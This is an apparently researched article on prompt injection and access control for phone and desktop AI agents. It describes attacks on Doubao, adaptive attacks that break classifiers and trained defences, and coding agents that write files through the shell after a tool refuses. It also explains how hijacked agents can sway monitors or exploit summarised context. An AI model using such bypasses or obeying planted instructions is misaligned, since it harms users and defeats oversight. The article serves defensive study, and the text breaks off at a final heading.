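Zou and colleagues tested an earlier version of Doubao, a commercial product. In one test, the user asked it to check a recent email that contained a phishing link. Doubao opened the link without checking the address. When the page failed to load inside the email app, it copied the address into a browser and tried again, which would have been helpful if the link had been genuine. Its final report did not warn the user.

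The forged notice that a malicious app put on Doubao's virtual screen worked similarly. Doubao treated the notice as a required step before reading the user's email, and tapped it. The malicious app could redirect that tap to a hidden action, such as confirming a subscription, while Doubao kept waiting for the email to load.

Both tests are single demonstrations, so they show that the failures can happen, but not how often. In the same series of tests, Doubao refused to delete emails or transfer money. A hijacked Doubao might therefore not carry out some of the most damaging actions, but the paper does not report whether Doubao still refused when under attack.

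A second team found a similar mix of safeguards and gaps in an unnamed phone with a built-in agent. *When AI starts to take actions*, Shi's abstract for a conference talk, reports that researchers steered the agent into giving access to private messages, media and memory. One of their techniques still worked in February 2026, after changes to the cloud-based defences. The abstract gives no success rate either.

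### Defences in the prompt, the model and the filter

Classifiers, delimiters and training on examples of attacks don't change what the agent is allowed to do. Neither does repeating the user's instruction after the outside content so that the model doesn't lose track of it.

Such defences often perform very well in the papers that introduce them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because the tests use fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks not adjusted to the defence. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. Some attacks were programs that proposed a text, observed the result and revised it. The team also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

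On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against delimiters and repeated instructions, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. One reason is that an attacker can present the malicious action as something the agent must do before it can complete the user's request. Repeating the request does not make this false prerequisite seem less necessary.

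The standard AgentDojo attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but an adaptive search raised the rate to 96%. Many of the successful attacks on trained models imitated system messages. This fits the earlier finding that injections succeed when a model mistakes the role of a passage.

The classifiers were only slightly harder to get past. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a classifier strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate messages that the assistant needs to read.

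Some defences rely on attackers not knowing how they work. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs, since those actions probably came from the outside text. An automated attack still succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers knew nothing about MELON, and 95% of the time once they knew how it worked.

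These results don't show that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, but did not measure how much effort that would take. They deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power and, in the classifier tests, access to the detector's confidence score. They accept that classifiers can stop unsophisticated attacks. But the human competitors had less information than the automated attacks and still broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the competitors as a group succeeded in all of them.

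The experiments did not involve phones. Jin and colleagues provide the closest mobile comparison, and they also found low success rates for fixed templates and high ones for attacks that adapt. For a developer, a low success rate against a published list of attacks is therefore a minimum requirement, and it gives little idea of how the product will hold up against an attacker who studies it.

### From one attempt to a hundred

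An attacker who can send one message can usually send more. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If *n* attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a defence stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts may not be independent. A model that ignores a message today will probably ignore the same message tomorrow, so repeating it may achieve very little. In an extreme case, an attack might always work on 1% of users and never work on the other 99%. Sending 100 copies to one randomly chosen user would then still have only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who uses each failure to improve the next attempt can do better than the formula predicts. A developer can lower the attacker's chances by detecting the early attempts and blocking the rest.

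Whether attempts succeed independently of each other matters less to an attacker who has many targets. If the attacker sends one message to each of 10,000 agents and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of successes is 100, whether or not the outcomes are related.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how far real attempts can depart from the formula, which assumes that attempts are independent. VentureBeat reports the results from the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% after 20 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6% after 200. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder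 to attack than others. Safeguards lowered the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%, so the attacker was still more likely than not to succeed.

The same model stopped all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Quoting only that result would give a very misleading idea of how the model might behave when it operates a screen.

Newer models have improved on some of these tests. Citing the system card, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Each scenario allowed 200 attempts, and the summary doesn't make clear whether 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios that an attacker eventually broke. The defence is far stronger if it is the share of scenarios, because a 0.41% success rate per attempt would give an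 attacker a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts.

Progress is less clear for agents that operate a screen. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 got the best result so far on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. But Mythos 5's scores on safety tests for coding and computer use fell between those of two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

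Newer models seem to resist planted instructions better, at least in the settings their developers test most. The evidence is weaker for phones, where Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored most of the old templates but followed most of the adapted attacks. Fable 5's 0.41% figure comes from coding tasks and doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or later versions of Fable. Getting a useful figure for a phone agent built on any of these models would require testing it with adaptive attacks on the phone itself and reporting the number of attempts.

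## How should an agent's permissions be limited?

Adaptive attacks sometimes get past even well-defended models, so a phone needs limits that hold after someone has fooled the model. Android and iOS already have such limits for ordinary apps. An app declares the resources it wants, such as the camera or contacts, and the user grants or refuses access. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why this suits most apps. An app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can specify what it needs before anyone installs it, and outsiders can inspect the code to check whether it needs that much access.

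An agent's tasks vary, so the permissions it needs vary too. In one example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, but it needs nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent still needs to read it but no longer needs to write anything.

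An app permission can't limit an agent by task or by who gave the instruction, because it specifies only an app and a resource. In Du and colleagues' tests, an email made an agent look up the phone number of the user's father. The agent had a valid permission to read the contacts, and that permission applied even though the request came from a stranger.

Developers can't always work out the right permissions at the start of a task, either. Issue 745 may depend on another issue, and a helpful agent would read both before summarising. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this useful behaviour and prompt injection both rely on the agent's ability to change course in response to new text. They differ in where the text came from and how much it changes the task. Developers could clear the agent's context and work out its permissions afresh for every request, but the agent would then forget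 what it had learned.

### What Doubao is allowed to do

Zou and colleagues examined the permissions of the earlier version of Doubao they tested. One component can record audio, read protected settings and list every app on the phone. Another, AutoAction, carries out tasks on the screen. It can read the image on the display, capture protected video output, inject taps and other input, and list, reorder or close running tasks. It also uses hidden system interfaces to open apps on virtual displays.

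Most of these powers have an obvious use, since an agent can't book a taxi through an app's screen without seeing and tapping it. But the agent keeps the same powers whatever the task. Zou and colleagues call this "God Mode" and warn that an attacker who takes over the agent has in effect taken over the phone.

Doubao has some limits, but they are coarse. Android lets an app mark a screen as secure, which blocks screenshots. In the tests, this mark prevented Doubao from seeing the screen, even though one of its permissions covers secure video output. The mark applies to the whole screen, so hiding a password from an agent also hides the "Next" button beside it.

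Doubao also stopped working with whole classes of apps, including banking and instant messaging. This protects those apps, because nobody can trick an agent into using an app it can't open. But the agent also can't use them for legitimate tasks, such as checking its owner's bank balance, and the exclusion doesn't limit what it does in the remaining apps.

### A check that the agent cannot bypass

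Operating systems control untrusted programs with a reference monitor, a component outside the program that checks every sensitive action. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply three long-established criteria for these monitors to agents: a program must not be able to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and people must be able to verify that it works. They conclude that rules written into a prompt meet none of the three.

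Developers can also have a second model approve or refuse the agent's actions. This is better than a rule in the prompt, but Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that a model can serve as a reference monitor. If the model refuses 99% of forbidden actions, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy.

Two teams have compared agents with operating systems to find out which protections agents lack. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user and the software that runs it as the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to files and hardware. Tools correspond to system calls, the fixed set of requests that programs can make to the kernel. The comparison is useful because an operating system has to stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing email, and an agent's software should likewise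 stay secure when the model follows an injected instruction.

Li and colleagues listed 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for an equivalent of each in current agents. Eleven had carried over with their protection intact, while 65 were missing, most of which were protections. They say this is because operating-system developers assumed that a running program might be hostile, whereas agent developers treated the model as cooperative.

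The count depends on how the mechanisms are divided, so the team's experiments are more informative. They tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the file-editing tool refused to write to a file, the agent could still write to it through the shell, because the check applied only to that tool, not to the whole process. Sub-agents inherited all the permissions of the agent that started them. A model that monitored permissions received text that the agent controlled, so a hijacked agent could try to influence the monitor. These experiments show that the boundaries have gaps, but not how often an attacker would get through them.

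Phone agents that work through the screen are also harder to restrict, because a monitor that receives only "tap at these coordinates" can't tell whether the tap pays a bill or closes a window. Christodorescu and colleagues describe one solution for browsers, a system called ceLLMate. It checks the web requests that clicks produce instead of the clicks themselves, because people can write rules based on what those requests mean.

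### How Aura checks each step

Aura, a design that Zou and colleagues published in February 2026, avoids the problem by replacing most screen control with structured requests between agents. The researchers have built it only on a simulated phone. A system agent interprets the user's request and makes a plan, but it can't operate other apps. Each app agent works inside its own app and receives only the details it needs for its part of the plan. Every message between them goes through the Agent Kernel, which runs in a hardware-protected part of the phone. The phone verifies the kernel's code at startup, and no agent can run if this check fails.

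This division already removes some risks. A booking agent in Aura has no access to notifications, so it can't leak a private message that arrives while it is booking, whereas Doubao's screenshots would include the message.

Each app agent also has a fixed ceiling, *S*_max, which lists every permission it may ever request and every internet domain it may contact. The developer declares the ceiling, and a central registry reviews it and signs it as part of the agent's cryptographic identity. When the system agent plans a step, its language model works out which permissions the step needs. This set is *P*_req, and the kernel checks that

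*P*_req ⊆ *S*_max

which means that every permission in *P*_req must also be in *S*_max. If one isn't, the kernel refuses immediately. The paper's example is a calculator that requests access to the contacts. If the check succeeds but the agent doesn't yet hold the permission, the kernel asks the user.

Sensitive calls always pause for checks, even when the agent has permission to make them. These calls include payments, changes to stored data, access to contacts or location, new software installations and anything sent over the network. The kernel first checks labels that show whether the data involved came from an outside source. It also drops any network request whose destination doesn't match a domain in *S*_max. Finally, a second language model compares the proposed action with the user's request and the steps so far, then either lets the action proceed or asks the user to confirm it.

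Suppose a user asks a booking agent for a train ticket, and the agent tries to read the user's contacts. If the agent's developer never declared access to contacts, the kernel blocks the attempt, and text on a web page cannot override the block.

But the app might let people book tickets for friends, which would put contacts within *S*_max. The subset check would then succeed even though this journey doesn't require contacts, because it tests only whether *P*_req is within *S*_max, not whether it is as small as it could be. If the agent still holds permission from an earlier booking, the kernel doesn't prompt the user for it again. The call still pauses, but the decision now depends on the second model, which has to identify contacts as unnecessary for a one-person ticket.

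If that model makes a mistake, the agent may try to send the contacts to someone. The kernel would block an unknown server but not the booking company's domain, and an attacker could have an account with that company, so the second model would again have to detect the problem.

| Aura's check | What decides | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| *P*_req lies within *S*_max | A fixed rule, applied to a set that a model proposed | A permission the app may use but this task doesn't need |
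| The agent holds the permission | A fixed rule, then the user if the permission is missing | A permission left over from earlier, or one the user grants without thinking |
| Sensitive calls pause | A fixed rule | A harmful call that nobody put on the list |
| The destination is on the list | A fixed rule | Data sent to an attacker through an approved service |
| The action fits the request | A model, then the user if the model has doubts | An action that the attacker has made look like part of the task |

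The fixed rules therefore limit the possible damage, and models make most of the finer decisions within that limit. This is still much better than Doubao's arrangement, where the damage could extend to almost the whole phone.

Aura also has an optional faster mode. Once a type of operation has passed the model's check, later operations of that type run immediately while the model checks them in the background. If the model finds a problem, the kernel withdraws the approval and warns the user. This could work well for actions the user can undo, but a warning does little to help after private data has left the phone.

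### Three other systems and their test results

Three other systems also put the check outside the agent's model, but they differ in what their rules describe.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, which ties each rule to a function and a purpose. For example, if the user wants to clear out temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user wants to delete a particular file, the agent may do so only if the request mentions that file and the system does not depend on it. A model reads the user's request once per task to identify the purpose. To apply these rules to taps, CSAgent's tools analyse an app's source code in advance and work out which function each button triggers.

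*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that the agent can't change. SEAgent labels every tool, agent and database, for example by how sensitive it is and whether outsiders can influence its content. As the task proceeds, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between them, and its rules forbid certain paths. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change that follows unfiltered content from outside.

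*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules at a lower level, inside the Linux kernel, where it can monitor every program that an agent starts, including those started by a script the agent wrote earlier. This closes the kind of gap that Li and colleagues found, where the agent used the shell to get around a refusal. A rule can block an operation, kill the program responsible or only notify the agent, and ActPlane reports to the agent which rule it broke.

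| System | Test result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CSAgent | Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 47% to 2% | Tasks took 48% longer on AgentDojo and less than 5% longer on two other benchmarks; the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54% to 35% |
| SEAgent | No successful attacks on AgentDojo or InjecAgent; an unprotected agent had a 39% rate on AgentDojo | Wrongly blocked 5% of harmless tasks that used three or more tools, and none that used fewer |
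| ActPlane | Stopped 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes | Triggered on 16% of tasks that were already safe; programs ran 1.9% to 8.4% slower |

Gong and colleagues' abstract reports better figures for CSAgent: 99.36% of attacks blocked and 6.83% added delay. The delay must be a geometric mean, because an ordinary average of three delays that include 48% can't be lower than 16%. The 99.36% also comes from a geometric mean, and two of the three benchmarks behind it contained no live attacks. In those two, the researchers paired users' requests with actions that didn't match and checked whether CSAgent detected the mismatch. The AgentDojo result is therefore the best guide to how CSAgent would handle an injection.

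On AgentDojo, CSAgent completed fewer tasks mainly because many of them depended on email or the web, which the researchers had marked as untrusted. They ended each task at the first refusal, whereas a real product could ask the user and continue. They also marked local files and calendars as trusted. Nassi and colleagues took control of Gemini through calendar invitations, so a phone with the same settings would trust a channel that attackers have already used.

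SEAgent's 0% is the strongest security result of the three, but it comes from a blunt rule. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent made only two. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. People often want an assistant to do similar things, such as read an email and then add the date to a calendar. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent both false alarms but would also mean trusting text that anyone can edit.

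In a separate test with its memory component switched on, SEAgent made 68% of its tool calls correctly, compared with 73% for an unprotected agent. The gap came from tasks with two tools, where SEAgent scored 50% and the unprotected agent 74%. SEAgent also took about three times as long as the unprotected agent on tasks with one or two tools. Because it allows any action that matches no rule, it offers no protection against a harmful path that nobody anticipated.

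ActPlane's result is harder to apply to prompt injection. Its 361 test tasks came from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark in which the task itself calls for something unsafe, such as copying credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Before each task, a model wrote rules based on the task description, which often named the dangerous file or command. An instruction hidden in a later email would not be in that description.

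The 28 unsafe outcomes that ActPlane missed were harmful messages, harmful text inside files, and changes made within online services. These gaps matter for a phone assistant, which does much of its work in messages and online services. Android is built on Linux, but Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on a desktop computer. On a phone, the kernel could detect a banking app connecting to its server, but not whether the agent's tap had paid a bill or checked the balance.

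A separate test of ActPlane covered 114 cases in which an agent broke a project's rules, and counted how often the agent ended up complying. It did so in 86 cases with ActPlane, compared with 38 to 44 with three systems that check prompts or tool calls. When the researchers replaced ActPlane's explanations with a bare refusal, the number fell to 27, although ActPlane still detected almost as many violations. A well-behaved agent needs to know why a monitor refused its action, or it may look for another way to do the same thing.

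### Who writes the rules?

All of these systems move part of the problem from the agent to whoever writes its rules. In Aura, developers propose the ceilings and the registry checks them, so a careless registry would approve ceilings that are much too high. SEAgent needs a label for every tool. Ji and colleagues had a model suggest the labels and a person correct them.

Writing good rules takes knowledge that no single party has. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. Of the 1,127 policies covering behavior that a computer could in principle observe, only 26% contained everything needed to enforce them. Most of the others required information about the project. For example, an instruction to run the tests before saving a change doesn't specify the command that runs them. Another 9% required information about the current task. A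 rule for a phone assistant, such as "don't message people I don't know", has the same problem because it doesn't specify whom the user knows.

A model can fill in these details while the agent is working, but the results are inconsistent. Gong and colleagues had a model write rules for the same functions several times. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, the versions had an average similarity of only 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. On AgentDojo, an agent that wrote and checked its own rules before each action took about twice as long as an unprotected one. Attacks on it succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 2% for CSAgent.

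CSAgent therefore has a model draft the rules during development, when there is time to use a stronger model and have a developer correct its mistakes. Everyone who uses the app gets the same rules, so each correction helps them all. The drafts still have gaps. After one round of revision, CSAgent blocked every case in the two benchmarks with mismatched actions, but the team had seen the failures before revising the rules, so the result shows that the rules can be fixed but doesn't show that they are complete. CSAgent's method for screen-based apps also requires their source code, which app developers have but a phone manufacturer may not.

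ActPlane has the agent write some of its own rules, since the agent has the most information about the task. A hijacked agent could write rules that suit the attacker, so agents can only add restrictions and can't remove or weaken any rule that was in place before they started. Zheng and colleagues claim safety guarantees only for those earlier rules. The rules an agent adds later help it avoid mistakes, but a hijacked agent could simply not write them.

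This principle would also make sense on a phone. People would set the maximum permissions before the task, and models could only reduce them. A model fooled by an attacker might then fail to remove an unnecessary permission, but it could never grant a new one.

Users can also set the rules, usually by answering confirmation prompts. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of these prompts and grant more access than they should, as they did with mobile apps. In SEAgent, one such decision can have lasting effects, because choosing "Always allow this pattern" creates a permanent exception that overrides the system's other rules.

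### What current products enforce

Google's framework for letting an assistant operate Android apps uses six-app sessions and asks for consent, which comes closer to limiting permissions by task than ordinary app permissions do. But it limits which apps the assistant can use, not its actions within them. If a session includes an email app, the assistant can both read and send email, even if the user only wanted a summary. Gemini adds a restriction on payments by stopping before checkout.

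The Play store bans autonomous use of the accessibility interface. Google can reject or remove an app that breaks this rule, but the rule provides no check on individual taps while an agent is running, and it doesn't cover apps that people install from elsewhere.

Functions that developers publish for agents allow finer control, because a monitor can check an action such as "send this message to this person." Google's AppFunctions works this way. Gong and colleagues place Apple's method of connecting app actions to Siri in the same category, in which an agent can do only what developers have made available. Such an agent can't use an app whose developer has published nothing, while an agent that works through the screen can attempt almost anything.

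Many desktop agents start with much broader access. Li and colleagues found that coding agents run by default with all the permissions of the user who started them, although approval prompts and sandboxes (restricted environments that separate a program from the rest of the computer) can reduce that access.

Pirch and colleagues tested how well such restrictions work in four general-purpose agents. They tried 16 attacks, some through messages and others through malicious add-on skills, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. NemoClaw, which puts OpenClaw inside a sandbox and filters its network traffic, was vulnerable to 11.

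IronClaw and Nanobot were each vulnerable to seven attacks, although IronClaw was designed mainly for security and Nanobot to be small and simple. Four other attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, partly because it lacks the features they target, so the result doesn't show that IronClaw's protections are better than Nanobot's. Leaving out features seems to have been about as useful here as adding defences.

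### When an allowed action does harm

NemoClaw's network filter stopped the agent from fetching arbitrary web pages, but the agent could still message people it had no reason to contact. None of the four agents prevented this. The owner used the messaging service to talk to the agent, so the service was an approved destination, and a filter that checks only the destination can't block messages by recipient.

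An action can also be harmful when it is exactly what the user asked for. Zou and colleagues asked Doubao to forward the latest message to a contact. The message contained a verification code, and Doubao forwarded it without a warning. The task required permission to read and send the message, so a stricter permission system would probably not have prevented this.

Aura has its own version of this problem, which Zou and colleagues call contextual blindness. The kernel and the system agent don't see the raw content inside each app, so they may approve an instruction to post a comment without knowing that the comment is abusive or advertises something illegal. The proposed solution is for each app agent to check content itself and refuse when necessary. The app agent can see the content it is judging, but the phone's safety then depends partly on how careful each app's developer has been.

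Rules about the details of an action can catch some of these cases. One of CSAgent's example policies allows the agent to send an email only if the user has explicitly provided the recipients. This would prevent a stranger's email from making the agent send private information to the stranger's address. It would also prevent the agent from replying to "whoever wrote to me about the flat", a request that many people would expect an assistant to handle.

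Ji and colleagues successfully attacked CaMeL, a system that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside content. In their smart-home test, the owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker had added text to the message that substituted a different ID, so the agent gave the attacker access instead.

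The task required both steps, so the agent needed permission for both. SEAgent's rule against sensitive actions that follow outside content would probably have blocked the attacker, but it would have blocked the daughter too. Distinguishing them would require a record of who supplied the ID and whether the owner had approved that specific ID.

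## How can the phone tell who is asking and what the user approved?

Before an agent acts, the phone must check four separate things: whether the person giving the instruction is the owner, whether the program acting for the owner is the real agent, whether the app the agent is about to use is the real app, and whether the owner approved this action with these details.

Answering one of these questions correctly doesn't answer the others. In the smart-home attack on CaMeL, the owner, agent and door lock were all genuine, but the owner had never approved the ID that the agent entered. A counterfeit banking app can steal the owner's password even if the owner approves every step.

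### A trusted sender can deliver a stranger's words

Agents such as OpenClaw receive instructions through chat, so they depend heavily on checking who sent a message. Pirch and colleagues describe a gateway that blocks events from senders who aren't allowed to talk to the agent. Some agents use a pairing procedure, and others keep a list of approved accounts. Once an event passes this filter, the software puts it into the model's input as the user's prompt.

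The gateway stops strangers from giving the agent orders directly. But anyone who takes over an approved account can get through it, and it doesn't check what the agent reads later. In Pirch and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The gateway checks this request but not the forecast, which comes from a weather service and which the agent adds to the same list of messages as the request. A schedule can also start the agent, and those runs have no sender to check.

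Authentication has the same limit on a phone. WhatsApp may correctly show that a message came from a colleague's account, but the colleague may have forwarded a stranger's text. Even if the colleague wrote "please send me the contract", that is a request to the owner, who may not want to send it. Whether the agent should treat the message as a command depends on what authority the owner has given the colleague, which can't be determined from the sender's identity alone.

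### Counterfeit apps

Zou and colleagues tested whether the earlier version of Doubao could recognise a fake app. It opened a counterfeit when the user asked for WeChat, and another when the user asked for Gmail. Their published evidence is a set of screenshots, and they don't report how many trials they ran.

Doubao identifies apps by their icons, the text on the screen, their package names (Android's identifiers for installed apps) or deep links (addresses that open an app). Attackers can imitate icons and choose misleading package names. Checking the app's cryptographic signature would be much safer, because a counterfeiter doesn't have the real developer's signing key.

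The attacker still has to get the fake app onto the phone. The agent may then complete the attack itself, as the agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests did when they typed WeChat credentials into a fake login page.

### Can an app recognise an agent?

Android gives agents no standard way to identify themselves to apps. Zou and colleagues point out that an app's malware defences may treat an agent's taps as an attack. The developer then has to weaken those defences or block agents altogether.

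Some apps try to recognise automation from behaviour. Agents tend to swipe in very straight lines, tap for almost no time and pause while the model is working. The motion sensors also pick up the slight movement of the phone when a person touches it, which a simulated tap doesn't cause.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ActReal*, tested whether these methods still work when the agent is part of the system. Such an agent may control both the touches and the sensor readings an app receives, so ActReal generates the two together. On average, detectors classified 77.5% of the generated actions as human, and 71.1% when they could examine touch and motion together. The researchers assumed that the detectors' developers knew about ActReal and had trained on examples of its output. In tests on two phone models with three agent frameworks, the share classified as human ranged from 48.1% to 95.3%,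 depending on the action and the signals available.

These rates are for single actions, but an app can observe many actions. If each action had an independent 71.1% chance of passing, only about 3% of ten-action sequences would raise no alarms. But an app can't lock someone out over one odd tap, so a practical detector has to tolerate some alarms. Wang and colleagues left out banking and payment apps, where behaviour is only one of several checks. Their results suggest that an ordinary shopping or social app can't rely on motion sensors to detect an agent that controls the readings.

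### How Aura identifies agents and apps

Aura, the design by Zou and colleagues that sends every request through an Agent Kernel, gives each agent an identity that the phone can check. This relies on a registry run by phone makers, operating-system vendors and others. Developers enrol through vetted accounts and keep their signing keys in secure hardware. The phone has the registry's public keys built into its startup process, so an attacker who compromises the main operating system can't substitute a false registry.

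When a user installs an agent or first logs in to it, the kernel has the phone's protected hardware generate a pair of keys. The private key never becomes available to ordinary programs. The kernel sends the public key to the registry with the agent's identifier and permission ceiling. If the registry accepts the request, it issues a signed identity card:

*C* = Sign(*ID* ‖ *K*_pub ‖ *S*_max)

*ID* stands for one combination of developer, app and user account, *K*_pub is the public key, and *S*_max is the ceiling. The double bar joins them into one record. The signature covers the whole record, so raising the ceiling or swapping the key makes the card invalid.

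The kernel then ties the card to the installed app, using the app's package signature and the user ID that Android assigns to it. When the agent starts, the kernel checks the card and issues a session token, which the agent must present with every sensitive request. The kernel gets the identity of the requesting process from the operating system, not from the process itself. If another program steals the token and tries to use it, the kernel rejects the token. If the agent restarts, the agent needs a new token.

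App agents also sign what they send back, such as search results or a price. The kernel checks the signature and evidence such as the time before passing the information to the system agent.

These steps would prevent a fake WeChat from using the real WeChat's identity. The counterfeiter could still apply for a card under another name, so the registry has to vet developers properly. Zou and colleagues suggest that apps display a short fingerprint of their cards for users to check, but few people seem likely to do so.

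Aura's check on the user is weaker. It binds the system agent to the active account, which doesn't establish who is holding an unlocked phone.

A signature also can't show that content is harmless. If a stranger sends a hostile email, the real email app will sign it along with everything else in the inbox. The calendar invitations that hijacked Gemini were likewise real entries in Google Calendar. Aura therefore treats signed results as untrusted data. It encloses them in labels that tell the model not to follow any commands the results contain, and marks them so that later checks can take their origin into account. Like other defences written into a prompt, the labels work only if the model obeys them, but the later checks don't depend on that.

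### What an approval prompt has to show

A confirmation prompt has to state the action that will follow, including the recipient and any amount, to prevent the kind of misread approval behind the Gemini notification attack. It should take these details from the pending request rather than from the agent, because a hijacked agent can describe a payment to an attacker as this month's rent.

Even accurate details in an approval prompt may not be enough for the user to judge the request. Few people know their landlord's account number by heart, so a prompt that shows only the number gives them little to check. The prompt would be much more useful if it warned that the number came from an email and differs from the one the user gave earlier.

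The user's answer also has to come through a channel the agent can't write to. Android's installation prompts didn't stop the most capable agent in Du and colleagues' tests, because it could press the button itself. Other programs can interfere too, as when a malicious app put a false notice on Doubao's virtual screen. Zou and colleagues describe the underlying gap as mobile systems' lack of a trusted user interface.

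Aura requires the user to physically approve, on a confirmation card, any sensitive action that uses data from an untrusted source. Before personal details go to a cloud model, another prompt lets the user send them, remove them or end the session.

None of this helps if people approve prompts without reading them. If users did so 90% of the time, a perfectly designed prompt would stop at most one attack in ten. Ashwini Rao, co-founder of the security company Eydle, argues that consent fatigue is "exponentially worse" with agents because they carry out long tasks with many steps. Her remark appears in a Google blog post without supporting measurements. The reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them.

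### When a summary replaces the user's words

Some systems infer what the user has approved from the request, so they don't have to ask for approval as often. One of these, Progent, uses a language model to turn the request into a policy that lists the tools the agent may use and restricts details such as the recipient of a payment. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy. If the user asks only how much they spent in March, the policy allows no transfers, even if the bank records contain instructions to make one.

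This works only if Progent reads what the user wrote. In a long session, compaction replaces earlier messages with a summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. A system that looks for the latest user message could therefore treat the summary as the user's request.

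In the researchers' banking example, the user asks about spending, and a hostile transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the transfer, but the summary then lists it as unfinished work, and the next policy permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker.

As supplied, Progent writes one policy per session, so a later summary can't change it in this way. But that policy can't adapt to new requests. In sessions with two harmless tasks, agents completed the second in only seven of 60 cases. When Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for each request, the number rose to 41. They used this more practical version in their tests, but compaction can cause it to write the wrong policy.

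They tested whether the summary's position mattered by running attacks on banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was in the user's position, and in none of 28 when the same text was labelled as a tool result. In a larger test after compaction, attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 without it, so Progent had lost almost all of its protective effect.

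Those tests used GPT-4o mini, an older, small model, to write the summaries. The newer GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 were better at recognising planted instructions. They flagged the instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, and the policies then rarely included those details.

The newer models did much worse when the attacker planted a false fact instead of an instruction. In this test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what was in a notice, which contained a different account number as plain data. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

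When the researchers let an agent act on the faulty policies, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs, even though the user had given the correct account number and nobody had told the agent to ignore it.

### Why a better summary can't solve the problem

Fei and colleagues prove that no amount of improvement to the summary or the policy-writing model can fully fix this. Suppose a system sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote each part. Let *p*_L be the chance that it allows an action using an account number from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the chance when an attacker wrote the record. Then

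*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

where *P*_L and *P*_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of legitimate records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forgery is perfect, it accepts both equally often.

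This explains why the newer models caught instructions but missed false data. Bank records don't normally contain orders to an AI agent, so an order stands out. But a false account number in a landlord's notice looks just like a real one.

Removing the attacker's account from the summary does not always prevent a payment to it. Of 410 banking policies written from summaries that left out the account, none named it, but 78 still allowed a payment to it because they did not restrict the recipient.

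### Keeping the user's exact words

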